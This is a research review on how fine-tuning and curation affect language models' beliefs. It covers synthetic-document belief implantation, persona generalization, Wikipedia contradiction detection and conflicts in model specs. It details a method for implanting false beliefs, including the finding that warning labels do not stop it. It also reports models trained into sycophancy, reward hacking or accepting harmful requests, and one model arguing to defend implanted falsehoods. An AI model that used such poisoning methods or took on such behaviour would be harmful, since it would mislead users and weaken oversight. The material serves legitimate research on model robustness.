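*Believe It or Not*, the 2025 study that found little effect from citing prestigious sources, applies such tests to synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps.

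1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences, in several paragraphs.
2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes particular documents of each type, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
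4. They fine-tune the model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The training loss leaves out the marker.

The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens per claim and cost about $80 to generate. The training objective is pointwise, so any consistency in the model's beliefs has to come from the documents, which all describe the same imaginary world.

Besides asking about the claim directly, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the model wrote software for a smart oven, described safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To challenge the model, the researchers told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted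 the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

For most claims, the fine-tuned model used the false information in these tasks and kept to it when challenged. It sometimes tried to persuade the model challenging it that the claim was true. A persuasive system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) also influenced answers in the indirect tasks, but the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A technique for editing selected weights directly did worse, often implanting one consequence of the claim without the others. A judge model scored the answers but skipped ambiguous ones, so the results don't show how often the models hedged.

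When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, it answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in related tasks. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to anything else it knows, and we can't detect this by asking only direct questions.

The model also endorsed the claims as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English, even though the synthetic documents were in English. The UNESCO climate report found larger differences between languages, but it included languages with less training text, such as Swahili.

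Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as the best temperature. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught such models to question their firmly held beliefs.

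### Which false beliefs stayed brittle

How well a claim held up depended heavily on how plausible it was to begin with. The last column of the table gives the result of an experiment, described below, on a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Did a classifier detect it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
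| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some gave way | Yes |

The first row is a weak test, because the original model already rated many of those claims as plausible. Across all 24 claims, the best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave the false version in a multiple-choice question, which explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. So a model's existing beliefs limit what new documents can teach it, even when the documents all agree.

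Fine-tuning on consistent documents can still produce a model that contradicts itself when a new belief doesn't fit the old ones. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also used classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether it represents a statement as true. A classifier trained on 200 general-knowledge questions labeled most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were the obvious falsehoods. But the persuasive system prompt produced much the same result, even though the model abandoned those claims under pressure. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of a firm belief.

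A stricter experiment implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Each classifier was tested on a subject it had not been trained on. They detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

Even a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have detected traces of that. Slocum and colleagues also tested the method only on isolated facts, not on the large system of connected beliefs or the moral and political views that a worldview would normally include.

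### Learning the belief behind a reaction

The synthetic documents stated their claims outright. But developers who want to give a chatbot a character often train it on examples of how that character talks, and those examples may never state what the character believes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether a model learns the unstated belief anyway.

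The predictions come from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts. It also affects what they notice and remember, how they explain events, how they cope and what rules they live by. If a model learned the belief by training only on immediate thoughts, its responses in these other areas should change too.

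Wu and colleagues trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief first-person reactions to everyday situations such as a late bus. They trained six versions of each model, each on reactions written from a different belief about oneself: being worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The worthless version trained on about 340 reactions. The situations and questions were the same for all six versions, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

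To test the models, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers scored each reply by the average log probability that the model gave the reply's tokens, given the situation, and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice.

The main results come from 60 situations that required kinds of response the training had not covered. Before training, each belief accounted for an average of 16.7% of choices, since the six beliefs shared all the choices. After training, models chose the belief they had been trained on in 31 to 41% of situations. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

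The models had not just become gloomier or more cheerful. When a model chose a reply with the same outlook as its training, positive or negative, the reply matched the exact belief 46 to 52% of the time, compared with 33% if it had treated the three beliefs of that outlook alike. The belief in being unlovable was an exception, since training on it increased choices of "worthless" more. (The clinicians also confused those two most often.)

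Still, the trained models chose a reply expressing some other belief in 59 to 69% of situations, so they were far from expressing a single viewpoint. Much of the change was also a greater tendency to give certain kinds of reply, whatever the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score that each reply got after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.3 to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

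The training changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. In a test of factual questions that included "I don't know" as an option, the models trained on "incapable" gave that option 7 to 16 percentage points more probability than those trained on "capable". Without that option, both got about the same number right, so the "incapable" models knew just as much. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know". They were also more likely to stop trying after someone told them that an answer to a maths problem was wrong.

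As the researchers had predicted, models trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on "worthy". Other results matched the predictions less closely. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and the tendency to go along with a user's wrong answer didn't change. In negotiations, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable deals more often, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The effect on how often models said "I don't know" was less specific in Gemma 4 E4B, where training on the other negative beliefs also increased it.

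Wu and colleagues then varied the training text in two ways, first by changing who was speaking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the text presented the reactions as the model's own replies, 16.5 points when the same sentences were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Training a model on text that only quotes a viewpoint can therefore pass some of that viewpoint on, which is a problem for documents that describe a view in order to reject it.

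They also replaced some of the reactions with either neutral ones or ones written from another negative belief. Reactions from another belief made the result less specific to the intended belief than neutral ones did, by an average of 6.2 points. This is direct evidence that conflicting texts weaken a viewpoint more than irrelevant ones, though only for beliefs of this type and in one model.

### Sports teams and politics

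Fine-tuning a model on consistent answers may also fail to give it the worldview that people associate with those answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each training set had about 100 examples, each pairing the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with a team's name. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

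Both copies changed, but in much the same way. Terry asked them and the original model to rate their agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned copies spread theirs more widely. Both copies supported gun rights more than the original did, and both sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, where the original almost always gave it a 9. Neither copy shifted to the left or right overall.

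The two copies' explanations often conflicted with their ratings. After rating gay marriage 1 out of 9, the southern copy sometimes defended the rating, but other times wrote that it should have been a 9 or that marriage equality is a basic human right. The coastal copy once explained its support for abortion with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients. So the training made the model's opinions less coherent.

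Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or may have lost some of their ability to give sensible answers. Training a third copy on another kind of preference, such as favourite colours, would help test these explanations. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the sport content contributed to the result.

The difference from Wu and colleagues' result is not very surprising, because their training examples varied in content and a single belief explained all of them. A list of favourite teams is also consistent, but many different sets of political opinions fit it equally well.

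### How far a trained behaviour spreads

A model that learns a viewpoint may express it only in contexts that resemble its training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the context is a system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to act as a particular character. The paper proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that belong to particular prompts. If so, training in a context close to the default should change the model everywhere, while training in a distant one should have a more local effect.

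To test this, they trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had generalized:

$$\Delta = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

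For example, Llama was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others, so $\Delta$ was 9.6 points. If the behaviour is common under the training prompt, a $\Delta$ near zero means that it spread fully to other prompts.

They also measured how far each prompt was from the default before training. For this they averaged the model's internal values over 10,000 web texts, once under the prompt $s$ and once with no system prompt, to get the vectors $\mu(s)$ and $\mu(\text{default})$. The distance is

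$$d(s)=1-\cos\big(\mu(s),\mu(\text{default})\big)$$

averaged over several layers. The correlation between this distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The results in the body of the paper show that narrowness rises with *distance* from the default persona, not with *similarity* to it as the abstract states. The theory requires this, and the paper's other experiments support it. In one of them, the researchers first trained Qwen under a "playful mentor" prompt to reply as it would with no system prompt, which reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained behaviours under the mentor prompt, sycophancy spread much more widely ($\Delta$ fell from 26.0 to 5.6), and so did reward hacking (from 18.5 to −0.1).

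Distance is only part of the explanation. After the same preparation, $\Delta$ for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so the model still mentioned them mostly under the mentor prompt. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which contexts will generalize more narrowly than others, but not how far a behaviour will spread.

If beliefs follow the same pattern, a developer who wants a model to have one viewpoint should train it in its default context. A model trained to express Dennett's opinions after the instruction "You are Daniel Dennett" might express them only after that instruction. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four behaviours was a belief, but the study of first-person reactions gives some indirect support. Wu and colleagues trained their models to speak as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, then tested them without a system prompt and as a helpful assistant.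 The shift toward the trained belief persisted in both contexts in all ten models, but shrank to 44 to 88% of its original size.

Developers have run into the same issue when training a chatbot's character. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 report by OpenAI on a "nerdy" persona that training had rewarded for using metaphors about creatures. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins where they were out of place. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy and increased sycophancy. A more uniform personality can therefore come with less consistent beliefs. (Developers may also train on written principles that conflict with one another, which is a separate problem.)

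### What happens to the old belief

Fine-tuning may overwrite a belief or may only make another answer more likely in certain contexts. The experiments with synthetic documents provide evidence for both. For plausible claims, the model's answers were consistent with the new belief in every kind of test, and the first classifier labeled the old belief as false. For the law of gravity, the model returned to the old belief when it was prompted for criticism. Qwen's output described 350°F as the usual advice for cakes but rejected it, so the model still had the correct information.

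*Believe It or Not* also reports an attempt to teach a false claim without making the model believe it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend that it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claim. The researchers think the training affected how the model plays a role but did not change its ordinary answers. This fits the idea that models represent truthful speakers separately from others.

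Warnings alone had much less effect. The researchers added a notice to every synthetic document saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognize the notice when asked about it, yet training still implanted plausible claims about as well as before and became less effective only for obvious falsehoods. A warning to human readers not to trust a document may therefore not stop a model from learning its claims.

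Zhao and colleagues show that a model can keep an old tendency, in weakened form, after fine-tuning gives it an opposing one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100%. When a system prompt told the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests, it accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

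In a separate test, they copied the original model's activations into a single layer of a fine-tuned model as it read the prompt. This often removed much of the new behaviour. Copying worked best at the system prompt for behaviours that had stayed narrow. For behaviours that had spread widely, it worked best just before the reply, where the tokens are the same in every context.

These results agree with Pham and colleagues' finding that models trained on conflicting biographies tend to keep both versions of a fact. They also make it hard to establish that an old belief is gone, because even if a hundred prompts fail to bring it back, another might succeed.

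## Resolving contradictions in the source material before training

Before fine-tuning begins, a model has already learned both sides of many disputes, and the side that fine-tuning trains against may stay in the weights. In 2020, skybrian proposed that for factual uses, people should resolve inconsistencies themselves before training, so that the model learns from a relatively consistent corpus. skybrian's example was Wikipedia, whose editors have already removed the most glaring inconsistencies. skybrian thought this was why GPT-3 could sometimes answer factual questions correctly, but did not test the idea.

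### How Wikipedia's editors settle a conflict

Wikipedia's editors try to settle contradictions through research or argument. If they still disagree, they record who holds which view. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues asked eight experienced editors how they look for inconsistencies (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). The editors said they cross-check linked articles, search for keywords, read the talk pages where editors discuss an article, and check references. They found this work slow and tiring.

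Recording a dispute removes a contradiction without deciding who is right. "The ban helped the shops" and "the ban hurt the shops" can't both be true, but it can be true that the council says one and the traders say the other. In another of skybrian's examples, a model trained on equal amounts of ordinary and base-8 arithmetic would probably be bad at both, because it would see 7 + 1 = 8 in some texts and 7 + 1 = 10 in others. Stating the base likewise makes the two sums compatible, so both can stay in the training data.

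### Four ways to treat conflicting texts

Suppose a corpus contains four texts about a small town. One names Ana Ruiz as mayor and another names Tom Beck, who succeeded her in 2022. The other two disagree about whether banning cars from the centre hurt or helped the shops, which nobody has settled. A curator could treat each pair in four ways.

| Treatment | What the model learns about the mayor | What it learns about the car ban | What it loses |
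|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one text | Beck is mayor | The ban hurt the shops | Ruiz's time in office, and the fact that anyone disagrees about the ban |
| Date both | Ruiz in 2019, Beck in 2024 | A 2021 text reports harm, a 2023 text reports a benefit | Nothing about the mayor, but the dates may suggest that the later view of the ban replaced the earlier one |
| Attribute both | An old almanac names Ruiz, the town's website names Beck | Traders say it hurt, the council says it helped | A direct answer to either question |
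| Rewrite as one article | Beck succeeded Ruiz in 2022 | Traders and the council disagree | Whatever the writer leaves out or gets wrong |

Deletion gives the most uniform answers, but a model that has read only Beck's name may also give it when someone asks who was mayor in 2019. Deletion can also fail. *Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how pretraining data affect a model's behaviour, reports that removing documents relevant to a fact generally suppressed the learning of that fact but did not always prevent it, perhaps because other documents implied the same fact.

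Dates preserve more information, but they help only if the prompt indicates which date the question is about. Suppose 70% of the texts name Ruiz because she held office for longer. By the mixture formula, with years in place of authors, a perfect predictor answers "Ruiz" 70% of the time if the question gives no clue to the year. If the question is about 2024, the predictor gives most weight to texts that name Beck. A developer can get the same effect by putting the current date in every prompt.

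Attribution does not determine what the model will say when a user simply asks whether the ban hurt the shops, and the model may not stay neutral. In a follow-up to their experiment on writing styles, Li and colleagues began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, using two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting facts. As with the styles, the model came to favour whichever group agreed more often with the other biographies, so attributed texts can teach it which source to believe.

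Describing a source as unreliable may also have too little effect. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor had picked a certain option. The prompt gave the probability $r$ that the predictor was right, and explained that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the predicted option should change by a factor of

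$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The prediction carries no information at $r=25\%$, where the factor is 1, and rules the option out at $r=0$, where the factor is zero. Both models still shifted substantially toward the predicted option in both cases. The experiment tested prompts rather than training, but its result is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that warnings on synthetic documents did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods.

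Rewriting can combine the other treatments, since a single article can give each mayor's dates in office and say who holds each view on the ban. This is roughly what a Wikipedia editor does. The writer must read both texts, though, and if the article replaces them, no other text will contradict the writer's mistakes.

### How consistent is Wikipedia?

skybrian also asked whether machine learning could notice the inconsistencies in Wikipedia. Five years later, Semnani and colleagues built a tool for the purpose, called CLAIRE. A language model splits an article into short factual statements. For each statement, CLAIRE searches the rest of Wikipedia, reads what it finds and uses that to choose its next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two things with similar names differ, or have the model explain a technical term. It then gives the statement a score between 0 and 1, where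 a higher score means that a conflict is more likely, and shows the evidence to a person, who decides.

Some contradictions can be found only by calculation. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would have made him 34.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 statements drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The researchers call 3.3% a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. But the sample is small, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so 1.6% is a safer minimum. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to 38 to 122 million contradictory statements.

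Nearly half of the flags (21 of 44) were false alarms. The researchers also tested CLAIRE on 478 statements that people had labelled, 41% of them inconsistent. It classified 69.3% correctly, whereas calling every statement consistent would have been right 59.0% of the time. When comparing a random inconsistent statement with a random consistent one, CLAIRE gave the inconsistent one the higher score about 75% of the time. These statements were harder than a random sample because a simpler program had already discarded the ones that seemed clearly consistent. A plain search followed by a single judgment did almost as well, with 69.0% classified correctly and 73% of pairs ranked correctly.

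CLAIRE is more useful as an assistant to human editors. Eight editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools, although the study was small and used articles that the researchers already knew contained several.

Many of CLAIRE's false alarms involved compatible statements. It confused people who had the same name, flagged numbers that differed only by rounding, and compared facts from different years. It also sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction, as with "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". A curator who deleted everything CLAIRE flagged would also delete some of the dated and attributed statements that editors write to settle conflicts.

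Most of the confirmed contradictions look like mistakes rather than disagreements. In the full labelled collection, 54.7% concerned numbers, and in 23.0% the numbers differed by one unit, often a year. Differing definitions accounted for 10.6%. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training may partly filter out scattered errors, so these mistakes may harm a model less than one would expect from their number.

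CLAIRE flagged statements most often in history articles (17.7%) and much less often in mathematics (5.6%). These can't be rates of confirmed contradiction, because even the mathematics figure exceeds the overall contradiction rate of 3.3%, but they suggest that editors should check history articles first.

The contradictions also affect tests of accuracy. In the fact-checking dataset FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported by Wikipedia conflict with another part of Wikipedia. A model that answers from one article can therefore be marked wrong because the dataset relied on another.

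### Filtering, rewriting and labelling web text

A corpus of a million documents contains about 500 billion pairs that might conflict. CLAIRE avoids comparing every pair by searching for related passages, but common methods for improving pretraining text don't check for contradictions.

A quality filter scores each document by itself, and the developer keeps those with high scores. This resembles a pointwise objective, since two well-written articles that contradict each other can both pass. Developers can also label each document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on models with 1.6 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, each document was preceded by the name of its website, which the model did not learn to predict. The last 10% of the text had no labels, because a model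 trained only on labelled text did badly without them. On one science test, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training.

The text came from a web corpus called DCLM, which a quality filter had already reduced. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Average of ten tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
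| With further filtering | 56.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| With 50% more text | 56.7 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| With source labels | 56.7 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

Labels improved the average score as much as adding 50% more text did. The 3.3-point improvement on TruthfulQA is the most relevant to factual accuracy. But it could be due to chance, because each test used at most 1,000 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of at least 1.5 points, and the researchers trained each model only once.

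Labels can also make a model's answers less consistent. When the researchers put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before a set of common-sense questions, the labelled model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of the message board 4chan. It therefore answered at least 7.3% of the questions correctly with the first address but incorrectly with the second. Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In the mixture formula, labels make the author easier to identify, which helps a model keep conflicting sources apart but doesn't reconcile them.

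Only some labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found that training with labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up and did better on later tasks. If this carries over to ordinary language, labels could hurt most on brief factual questions that name no source.

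Labels that rate a source's reliability can also be wrong, since whoever builds the system assigns them, and an attacker can change them without changing the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tests for this by swapping "high" and "low" labels and checking whether a fact-checking model changes its verdict. Its proposed remedy is to train the model on each claim with both arrangements of the labels and the same correct verdict. This should protect the model against false labels, but it also weakens the training signal for using accurate ones.

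The third common method is to have a language model rewrite web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared several ways of doing this by training models on the rewritten pages. Training on DCLM, a dataset that is filtered but not rewritten, gave an average benchmark score of 13.77. Training on pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.14, and training on pages turned into varied questions and answers gave 14.58. An encyclopedic style evidently does not bring the benefits of an encyclopedia by itself. This is unsurprising, since a model that rewrites one page at a time can't check it against other pages, and faithful rewrites of two conflicting pages will still conflict.

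A rewriter that changes the meaning of its source may also do better because it adds knowledge of its own. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web text without changing its meaning, and compares the results with freely generated questions and answers. It argues that much of the benefit of the free method probably comes from knowledge that the rewriting model adds. The new text might contradict itself less, because one model's beliefs replace those of many authors, but it would also repeat that model's errors.

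Factual accuracy can improve without any attempt to reconcile texts. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes many factual errors to the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus, which leads models to give a common answer when a rarer one is correct. The method collects a model's common answers to each category of question, trains the model to make them less probable, and then teaches it the correct ones. The paper reports significantly fewer factual errors on three benchmarks.

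None of these studies isolates the effect of removing contradictions. Filtering, rewriting and labelling all change other properties of the text, and the reported tests score each answer separately without checking whether the answers agree with each other. The closest evidence comes from small controlled experiments, such as one in which Pham and colleagues' models spread their probability over more answers after training on conflicting biographies. Testing skybrian's proposal on real text would require pretraining one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus with its contradictions reconciled, then counting each model's contradictions and errors separately.

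### Contradictions in written principles

Developers also train chat models on written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec. Other models may use the principles to grade or revise a chat model's answers, and developers then train the chat model on the grades or revisions. If two principles conflict, the chat model again learns from contradictory source material.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers added versions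 in which the user already leaned toward one of the values, and kept about 300,000 varied requests for analysis.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more. They set the threshold at 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 points or more, as when one strongly favours a value and another is neutral. On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

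To connect this disagreement to the principles, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed public document of its kind. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if they found that it violated the spec or that its compliance was ambiguous. All five answers failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

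If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. The researchers found examples of this when they read the requests. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also restrict information that could cause harm. When a request might be legitimate research or preparation for harm, answering can violate the restriction, and refusing can violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

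A conflict between principles can also go unnoticed when models all behave the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Principles about factual accuracy support the refusal, but others require models to present any point on the spectrum of opinion and to treat no topic as off limits.

The judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Any two agreed on 68 to 77% of answers. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one of the OpenAI models supplied it. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established theories. If models like these grade answers during training, one could reward an answer that another would penalize.

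The study compares different models' answers to the same request, so it doesn't show how often a single model contradicts itself. The models also differed in size and training data, and those from other companies were not trained on OpenAI's Model Spec. Some requests may be hard or fall outside the principles. Zhang and colleagues did not revise the Model Spec and retrain a model on it, so they have not shown that resolving the conflicts would make a model's behaviour more consistent.

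Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit rules for unusual cases. A developer could also rank the principles, which would settle a conflict without deleting either principle, but someone has to choose the ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier project that asked 1,002 people to help write a model's principles and found that different groups prioritized conflicting values.

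### What curation would cost

Checking English Wikipedia alone for contradictions would take about 8,000 people a full year. In Semnani and colleagues' study, annotators needed an average of 6.5 minutes to judge a statement, even with a report on the evidence. The study's extrapolation implies that the encyclopedia contains about 2.4 billion statements. If CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of these, as it did in the sample, people would have about 150 million statements to check, which would take 16 million hours. They would still have to decide which side of each contradiction was right.

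A language model could do the whole job more cheaply, but its errors would enter the corpus. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025 with 885,279 entries, is an encyclopedia produced largely by AI. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it examined derived from Wikipedia and were on average 90% similar to the originals. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were rated reliable, and those ratings came partly from Wikipedia's own editors. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, a tiny fraction of its citations, while English Wikipedia cited neither. The study didn't count false or contradictory statements, so it doesn't show whether Grokipedia is more or less consistent than Wikipedia.

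A curator's error can do more harm than the same error by one author among many. If a curator settles a dispute wrongly and edits every text to match, scattered mistakes become one consistent falsehood, a kind that training does not filter out.

Removing false statements could also make a model worse at recognizing them. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy corpus, the benefit of telling true passages from false ones falls from 0.72 bits when 80% of the passages are true to 0.08 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. Training on a perfectly clean corpus would therefore not reward the model for learning the distinction. Users will still show it false claims, and some will ask what flat-earthers believe and why. Attributing false claims to the people who make them avoids much of this loss because the claims stay in the corpus.

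Curated text is also only part of what a model sees in pretraining. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model and the published composition of its training data. Of about 3.5 trillion tokens, roughly 60% came from three collections of filtered English web text that no model had rewritten. The developers had chosen this text for its quality, but its pages still contradicted one another. A smaller set of reconciled articles would be one more source in that corpus, and the model would give it more weight only if the prompt or later fine-tuning favored it.
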